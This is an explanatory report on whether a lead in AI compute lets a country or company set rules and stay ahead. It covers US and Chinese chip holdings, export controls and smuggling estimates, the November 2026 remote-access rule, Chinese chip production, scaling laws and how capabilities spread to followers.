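# Compute Leads in AI: Whether Leaders Can Set the Rules and Followers Can Catch Up

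## What a compute lead is and what is claimed for it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that five US companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all Chinese companies together just over 5%. Despite this gap, Chinese models are only months behind. The strongest model that anyone could download and run in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 93 days behind the leading models open to the public.

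The mismatch matters because much policy is based on the assumption that compute determines who leads. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Supporters of the restrictions argue that more compute produces better models, that better models keep their owners ahead, and that whoever is ahead will shape the rules for everyone else. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

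### What compute is for

AI chips differ in speed, so the number of chips someone owns is a poor measure of their computing power. Chips are usually converted into H100-equivalents, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses rated speeds, but how useful a chip is in practice varies with the job.

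H100-equivalents measure computing capacity. Researchers measure the compute used for a particular task, such as training a model, by counting operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A follower with half as many chips as the leader can perform the same number of operations by running them for twice as long.

Developers spend compute in three ways:

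- Experiments are research runs that test whether a change to the algorithm, the data or the training method helps. Most experiments lead to no product.
- The final training run produces the model that the developer releases. It adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior.
- Serving users, or inference, takes compute for every answer the model gives, so the cost grows with the number of customers.

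Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users. In 2024, experiments used more of its R&D compute than final training runs did. Two developers with the same total compute can therefore have quite different amounts left for research, and one with a billion users has much less than its chip count suggests. A developer can also have enough compute to build a model but too little to serve everyone who wants it. Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

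### Frontier models and open-weight models

The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date, and a frontier model is one at that level. Developers keep models internal before release and never release some of them, so the public frontier may understate how far ahead the leaders are. Raschka gives the same caveat about the 93 days.

Most frontier models are closed. Customers send requests to a service that the developer or a cloud company runs, and the developer can charge for, monitor or refuse those requests. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters (the weights), and anyone with enough hardware can run the model, modify it and offer it to others. The developer loses control over how the model is used and cannot take the weights back, but it can rely on other people's chips to serve users.

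### Three ways to state a lead

A leader is the developer or country at the frontier, and a follower is one trying to catch up. The gap between them takes three forms, and people often switch from one form to another.

A compute lead is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

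A score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same test or index. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31 points.

Raschka measured the capability lag as a length of time, looking back for the first day a public closed model reached Kimi's score of 337.

If the frontier rises by *r* points a month, a follower with a gap of *g* points has a lag of roughly *g*/*r* months. The same gap therefore means a shorter lag when the frontier is moving faster, and if progress speeds up, the gap can grow while the lag stays the same. The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because no stronger open-weight model had come out in the 29 days between.

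A compute ratio can also be converted into a time lag, under the strong assumption that leader and follower both multiply their compute by *k* every year. If the leader has *R* times as much compute, the follower will reach the leader's present level after log *R* / log *k* years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. With *k* = 4 and a tenfold ratio, the lag is about 20 months. If capability depended on compute alone, the follower's models should trail by about that long. A lag of three or four months is far shorter, so either the last factor of ten in compute adds less capability than it seems to, or followers have some other way to make up the difference.

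### The chain of claims

The case for a compute lead as a source of power has three links:

1. Compute gives capability. The developer or country with more compute builds better models.
2. Capability gives lead time. Having built the better model, it stays ahead long enough to use the advantage.
3. Lead time gives influence. While it is ahead, others adopt its technology, its practices or its rules.

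The fullest public version of the argument is *2028* (2026), a paper by Anthropic, which sells frontier models and would gain from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors. The White House's web page for its *AI Action Plan* has a much shorter version that goes directly from size to influence: "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards."

The link from compute to capability would fail if the leader put its chips to other uses, such as ranking advertisements, or trained wastefully, or if a rival got more out of each operation. Capability depends more closely on effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips and methods ten times as efficient would have the same effective compute. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that policymakers came to treat compute as a measure of frontier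 capability largely because it is a single number that they can count and control. The quantitative support for doing so comes from scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers add compute and data. If the link from compute to capability fails, better models may still bring influence, but restricting a rival's chips is a poor way to stop the rival from getting them.

Even if more compute improves models as much as claimed, the leader's advantage might not last. Followers could match the leader's best model a few months later by reading published research, hiring people who know the methods, or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). How much this matters may depend on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) separates measures of performance that have a ceiling from those that do not. When there is a ceiling, the leader's advantage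 first grows and then shrinks, because the leader runs out of room to improve while developers who spend less keep improving. Without a ceiling, a developer that can keep outspending the others can stay ahead. Drafting routine letters plausibly has a ceiling, but it is much less clear whether scientific research or offensive hacking does.

A leader could also hold its position for years without anyone following its example. Customers might choose a cheaper model that meets their needs. Governments might legislate for their own markets regardless of where the best model comes from, and a state with a large market can regulate foreign developers without having its own frontier developer. Negotiating a standard or a treaty can also easily take longer than a lead of a few months lasts.

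### What kind of influence

The influence claimed for a compute lead is mostly agenda-setting power, the ability to decide which questions, practices and technical defaults others must respond to or adopt. This differs from coercion. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have shown how states at the hubs of economic networks can coerce others by cutting them off, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) applies the idea to frontier AI, where the hub is a few products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. Cutting a country off from a model hurts the country but does not by itself make it test its own models in a particular way, though the threat might help in negotiations.

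Agenda-setting takes three forms, and a lead might bring one without the others.

Technical defaults are the interfaces, file formats, software tools and tests that people build around because others do. They spread through use, so the most widely used model may set them, even if it is not the most capable. An open-weight model somewhat behind the frontier could set them.

Safety norms are expectations about how a responsible developer behaves, including which dangers it tests for, what it publishes and when it holds a model back. A leader can start a norm by following it publicly. Norms have no legal force, so rivals can decline to follow, and how much they lose by declining depends on whether customers, investors or governments care.

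Binding rules are laws, license conditions and treaty obligations, backed by penalties. Only public authorities can make them, so a company's compute lead influences them indirectly, through legislators who borrow its practices or ask its advice.

### Companies and countries

Companies and countries can lead separately. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so the biggest owner of chips need not be the biggest developer of models. Nor does the developer with the most compute always have the best model. Epoch AI's estimates put Anthropic well behind OpenAI in compute at the end of 2025, and a year later an Anthropic model stood at the top of Raschka's chart. (Anthropic had moved to secure more compute in the meantime, so the comparison is loose.)

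A country's lead is steadier than a company's because it survives when one of the country's companies overtakes another. A government can also restrict exports or pass laws, while a company has its products, published practices and lobbying. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, so a measure that protects the national lead does little for a company that has fallen behind its American rivals.

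The lag of open-weight models is an imperfect guide to China's lag, although the two are often confused. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but some Chinese developers keep their best models closed, and some open-weight models are American. The leading American one in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The main views

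Anthropic and the White House both believe that the United States can keep a lead and that the leader will write the rules. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and a crackdown on unauthorized distillation could extend the lead to between one and two years.

Others think leads are too short to matter. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief that leads last the "durable lead assumption" and argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly to support it. The disagreement is partly about how much a few months matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, for the view that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI went rapidly from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

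A third position is that adoption matters more than leading at the frontier, because influence goes to whoever supplies the models that most people and businesses use. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the US, which has bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. In *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026), one investor predicts that open models will eventually handle 95% of business queries. The US government is pursuing adoption as well as invention, and *America's AI Action Plan* calls for spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards around the world.

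Finally, some argue that pursuing a lead creates the danger it is meant to avert. Abiri also argues this, saying that each country drops safeguards to avoid losing and all of them end up exposed to systems that nobody has made safe. Anthropic agrees that a neck-and-neck race would pressure developers to skip precautions, but concludes that the leader needs a bigger lead.

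## Who holds AI compute and how followers obtain chips

The size of America's compute lead depends on whether one counts the chips a country's companies own, the chips inside its borders or the chips its developers can use. The three counts are similar for the United States, but China's highest count is roughly double its lowest because Chinese developers rely heavily on smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

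### Ownership and location

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI found that their share was 63% in early 2024, using data on chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Chinese companies have a 5% share in the data, which excludes smuggled chips and some owners.

In October 2026 Epoch AI added a count by location, built from customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so trade records can show which countries import them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

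The American share is still growing. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the customs data, gives the United States 78% of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026. It also puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips, well above its share of performance, because so many of China's chips are weaker models. (The report wrongly places Epoch AI at the University of Washington, so its details deserve some caution.)

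Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 smuggled into China by then, roughly 3% of the total. Adding those brings China's share to about 9%. The comparison is rough because the customs figures run into 2026 and record where chips went, regardless of who owns them.

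Dividing 72 by 10 gives a lead of about seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* starts from a ratio of about six to one, comparing the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so China has to more than triple its stock every year to hold its share.

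### What national totals hide

No developer can use its whole country's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute, all American, together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to people running open-weight models, to AI for images, biology and robotics, and to recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see. The estimates for each developer are tentative, and the quality of the evidence behind them varies a good deal.

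| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Data center power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo about its rival; a large Amazon campus |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Two data centers in Memphis, plus smaller sites |
| Google DeepMind | probably just under half of Google's 5 million | Google's statement that about half its compute goes to its cloud business |
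| Meta's AI lab | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates of how much goes to recommender systems |

Google owned about three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, but it is unclear whether Google's AI lab could use more compute than OpenAI.

China's total, including smuggled chips, was around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was only slightly more than OpenAI had alone, and it was also split among Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and a number of start-ups. If one of them had a fifth of the total (a hypothetical figure), OpenAI's lead over it would be about four to one. A start-up would be much further behind. The national ratio is therefore a poor guide to the gap between any two developers. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States could not, which would give a single Chinese project far more than any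 Chinese company has now.

The leading American developers are also taking a larger share of the world's chips. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies that together hold a fifth of the world's compute kept quadrupling theirs each year while the total tripled, they would have two fifths in two and a half years and about 80% within five. Eventually they would run out of other companies' chips to rent and could grow only as fast as the industry makes new ones. Until then, renting lets compute change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor.

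A Chinese developer can get chips in four ways: importing them under license, buying smuggled ones, renting them in other countries, or buying chips made in China.

### Licensed imports

The US Commerce Department began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to stay within them. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before Commerce required licenses for that chip too in April 2025. The US government lifted the H20 restrictions in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

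The US government went further in December 2025 and allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, replaced its presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule's conditions are meant to give American buyers priority. A seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States, and the exports must not divert factory capacity from American users. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to avoid renting the chips to anyone under US sanctions.

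Very few chips have arrived under this policy. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping them, even though it holds some US licenses. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that China also withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so those chips would have added nearly as much compute as Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in over two years.

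Licensed imports are an unreliable source of chips because they require the US government, the Chinese government and Nvidia to agree at the same time, and for most of 2026 at least one of them did not.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country, and the top of the range would be more than half.

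Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling into China at two points, where chips leave the legitimate supply chain and where they reach buyers there, because every smuggled chip passes through both.

At the supply end, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations and got a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine tenths of this. In one, prosecutors say employees of the American manufacturer Supermicro diverted servers. In the other, chips seemed to be missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting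 median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI made an estimate from the buyers' end by multiplying the number of vendors in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Both numbers are very uncertain. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. After adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own shipments, it reached a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

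The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the supply side. Its range is narrower than either estimate's because Epoch AI averaged random draws from both, which cancels out some of the error. That is reasonable if the two methods' errors are independent, but they may not be, since both methods rely partly on the same investigative journalism.

Other smuggling estimates are similar, but they add less support than independent estimates would. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but it started from the CNAS figure. Epoch AI also borrowed much of its gray-market model from CNAS.

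The total number of chips allegedly smuggled to China depends heavily on one case, Megaspeed. In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them, without giving a number. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If none of those chips went to China, the total of public allegations falls by about two fifths. Epoch AI's model allows for this by letting Megaspeed's contribution go as low as zero.

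Trade statistics offer a way to check for chip smuggling without relying on reporters or prosecutors. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), who write for SemiAnalysis, a company that sells data on the chip supply chain, make a bigger claim in *No Red Flags*, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running on 1.9 gigawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would be roughly 1.3 million, near the top of Epoch AI's range, although by a later date. Part of their evidence is that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan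 records exporting to China. Some of this gap doesn't involve smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so an ordinary server that travels through Malaysia also adds to the gap. Prices are better evidence, because the average server in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade costs $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for an ordinary one.

Smuggled chips cost perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and the supply depends on intermediaries whom investigators can shut down. Reselling the chips is legal inside China, so enforcement has to happen elsewhere. On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations on its Entity List, which restricts what exporters may sell them. The listing does not remove chips already in China. Financing filings suggest that Moonshot rents restricted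 Nvidia servers there, although the company disputes the filings.

### Renting chips abroad

Remote access means renting chips in another country's data center instead of importing them. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally do this legally, even with chips it was not allowed to import, as long as neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company had its headquarters in China.

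Chinese firms came to depend on overseas data centers, which Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to them. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. That is reasonably close to the 53% implied by the other figures, if 30% of the compute is abroad and a third of the remainder is smuggled.

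Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, projected that the rented compute available to Chinese firms overseas would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

Rented compute, however, is the easiest to lose. A data center owner can cut off a tenant in a day, and an owner that wants more American chips has a strong reason to do so if the US government asks.

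### What the November 2026 rule restricts

Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips when the seller knows they are going to a data center that will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies if the company's parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

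The threshold for "significant" is low. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. Data centers networked to work as a unit count together. Since Colossus 1 alone has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, the rule affects research projects far smaller than a frontier training run.

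The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data center bought its chips for other customers and later starts to provide that much compute to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers at this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Those that continue without a license "face future export restrictions", so the threat is mainly to their supply of new chips.

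Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, are exempt because the bureau does not think they pose the same security threat. This could matter a lot to ByteDance and Alibaba. The exemption may be hard to enforce, since a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and an inspector would have to know which it was doing.

Three other parts of the rule bear on China's supply:

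- Sellers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipments.
- Chip designers in restricted countries have fewer ways to get advanced processors made by foreign factories.
- Countries that tolerate evasion may themselves face import restrictions or tighter controls.

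Under the rule, the bureau will review applications case by case rather than ban access outright, so how much compute Chinese firms lose will depend on how many applications it approves. The rule could also change, since the bureau is taking public comments until January 19, 2027. According to the press release announcing the rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the bureau to issue it ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The rule has at least one large gap, since Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

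Chinese companies reacted within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18 that reduced access to advanced computing power could slow development of a future version of its Hunyuan model, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centers. Both companies have some reason to prepare shareholders for bad news, but also reasons not to reveal a weakness to customers and rivals.

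The rule is already having some effect, though the bureau has not had time to enforce it. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, according to Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank. Nanos and colleagues also cite reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

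Ho expects Chinese companies to compete for the compute that remains inside the country. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba invested early in their own data centers and hardware, but Moonshot and MiniMax did not and may have to rent compute from these rivals. If Ho is right, the rule will do the most harm to some of the developers whose models have come closest to the best American ones.

### Chips made in China

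Chinese chipmakers are the only source of AI chips that does not depend on an American seller. The US government can still restrict the machines and parts that Chinese factories need, and its restrictions have kept output small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Limited equipment and capacity hold back China's chip production. Factories elsewhere print the circuits of the most advanced processors with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, but export controls keep those machines out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and has to repeat some of the steps, which costs more and spoils more chips. SMIC is also running at 98% of its capacity, by Ho's account, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

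The other limit is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data. Without enough of this memory, a fast processor is idle much of the time. A few South Korean and American companies make nearly all of the world's supply, and the United States restricts its export to China. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could drop to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Huawei plans large improvements in chip performance by 2030, but better designs do not help much if it cannot get enough memory to build the chips in volume.

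Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

Individual Chinese chips are catching up with Western ones on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But Epoch AI calls their software bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, while Nvidia's tools are well established. It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they can train on Chinese chips at a higher cost when they have to.

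### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export controls backfire. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, giving Chinese chipmakers money and experience that will help them improve. Continued sales would keep those companies dependent on American chips, and Washington could still threaten to cut them off. Nvidia would earn a great deal from the sales, but the argument has force even apart from that interest. Wang estimates that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, a very large share to leave to Huawei and its domestic competitors. Analysts who spoke to Kok and colleagues expect the November rule to make domestic chips a priority for China rather than a back-up plan.

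Beijing is pursuing chip self-sufficiency regardless of American export controls. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, Beijing restricted the chip, and it also held up the H200s, closing at least part of the Chinese market to Nvidia. It also has reasons for self-sufficiency that have little to do with AI controls. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. More lenient American rules might have slowed the effort somewhat, but they are very unlikely to have stopped it.

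The other reply is that Chinese chipmakers already have more customers than they can promptly supply. SMIC is nearly full and buyers are waiting a year, so extra demand mostly makes the wait longer. Over several years it could pay for new factories, but those factories would still need lithography machines and memory. Catching up would also require very fast growth. If Nvidia's output grows 2.7-fold each year, as newly installed AI compute did worldwide in 2025, Huawei would have to quadruple its output every year for four years to go from 4% of Nvidia's output to about a fifth.

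Rhodium Group, a research firm, published forecasts for two scenarios on December 2, 2026. In one, the US government makes a deal in which Chinese firms rent American chips through US cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses. Each scenario has one version with slow growth in Chinese chip production and one with fast growth. The forecasts give the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms.

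| US policy | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese production | 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal on remote access | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement gives the larger lead in both columns for 2030. That comparison is a little unfair to Huang, because it assumes that American policy doesn't affect how fast Chinese production grows, and he argues that it does. If strict controls cause the fast growth and a deal would have prevented it, the ratio in 2030 is 5 under either policy. So even on the assumption most favorable to Huang, strict controls leave the United States with the same relative compute in 2030 as a deal would, and a much bigger lead in 2027.

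The fast-growth case may also be too optimistic about China. Under strict enforcement, Chinese firms would have to reach a fifth of America's installed compute mostly with domestic chips. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's forecast of 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028, unless China makes or obtains far more memory than Epoch AI assumes.

Huang's argument is stronger for the years after 2030. In the fast-growth case with strict controls, China would have the same amount of compute relative to the United States as in a deal with slow growth, but it would make most of the chips itself, and the United States would have much less influence over it through licenses. Whether strict controls are worth that loss of influence depends largely on when the lead matters most. Anthropic and others who want tighter controls believe the United States has limited time to use its compute lead because AI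 may soon be able to improve itself, so they care more about the lead in 2027 than about anything that happens in the 2030s. Huang expects AI to keep developing much as it has, which would make a large lead in 2027 less valuable than China still needing American chips in 2035.

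## How more compute becomes more capable AI, and whether the gap closes

A lead in chips matters only insofar as it produces better models. Adding chips improves models fairly predictably, but with diminishing returns. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and methods improve, which helps both leaders and followers. Whether the gap closes depends on how quickly all this happens and, to a surprising extent, on how one measures capability.

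### Scaling

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. When researchers train models with different amounts of compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version, where *C* is the number of operations in training:

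loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the loss that remains no matter how much compute a developer uses. Using ten times as much compute cuts the rest of the loss by about 30%, and cutting the rest in half takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

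Training compute is also linked to what models can do, which matters more to buyers than loss. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Among models from the same developer and period, ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would lift a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% only to 95%.

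Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. Below the frontier, methods matter much more. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of each operation as small developers did, and even within one company, efficiency varied about 40-fold between models.

The frontier figure probably overstates the role of compute. The top models' training compute grew almost 5,000-fold in this dataset, but growth of fivefold a year would produce only a 25-fold increase in two years. Shared improvements in methods were worth a factor of 7.5 over roughly the same period. Because the statistical model adds contributions on a logarithmic scale, a 25-fold increase in compute would account for about 60% of the combined gain from compute and shared methods. The data also stop early in 2025, before GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI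 software progress* explains that OpenAI focused on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model.

### Why capabilities spread while the biggest investor stays ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of what happens as AI gets cheaper to train. A developer invests *i* dollars. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, *f_h*(*i*), and algorithms convert the operations into performance:

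*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*))

Each year, a dollar buys more compute, and a given amount of compute produces more capable AI. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Progress in software, which here includes better training data as well as better algorithms, is faster but much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it falls between twofold and 50-fold. If the best guess is right, the cost of training a model to a given capability falls about 15-fold a year.

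Suppose one draws a graph of performance against investment. The curve slopes upward, and each improvement in chips or software moves it up and to the left. This has two effects:

- The access effect is the fall in the investment needed for a fixed level of performance. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect is the rise in the performance that a fixed investment buys. Someone who still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a much better classifier than in 2017.

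The same shift in the curve that brings last year's best model within a follower's budget also lets the leader train a better one this year.

If a capability costs $1 billion to train today and a dollar buys 15 times as much effective compute each year as the year before, a developer that spends $1 billion on each model has the capability now, one that spends $100 million gets it in about 10 months, and one that spends $1 million gets it in about two and a half years. By the time the second developer gets it, the first one's $1 billion buys ten times as much effective compute as it did at the start. The capability spreads, but under these assumptions the developers stay in the same order, because the same spending buys everyone the same capability and whoever spends the most always has the most capable model.

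The basic model assumes that budgets stay fixed and that everyone benefits equally from better chips and software. Both assumptions favor followers. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later, an increase that few other developers could match. Leaders also keep some of their improvements to themselves. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4.

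Some improvements help large developers more even when everyone knows about them. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older type of network to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 for a training run of 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 for a run 30 times as large. If two developers with a 30-fold difference in compute both made the switch, the gap in their effective compute would grow to more than 120-fold. These were very small training runs, and it is uncertain whether the pattern holds at the frontier.

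### Ceilings, lock-in and contests

Pilz and colleagues discuss several circumstances that change this picture, and the most important for followers is a ceiling on performance. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further investment improves them very little. A ceiling can also be practical, as when an application responds to a fixed set of voice commands and does not improve when its model gets better at recognizing rare words. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, the performance effect stops helping it, while the access effect keeps bringing others closer.

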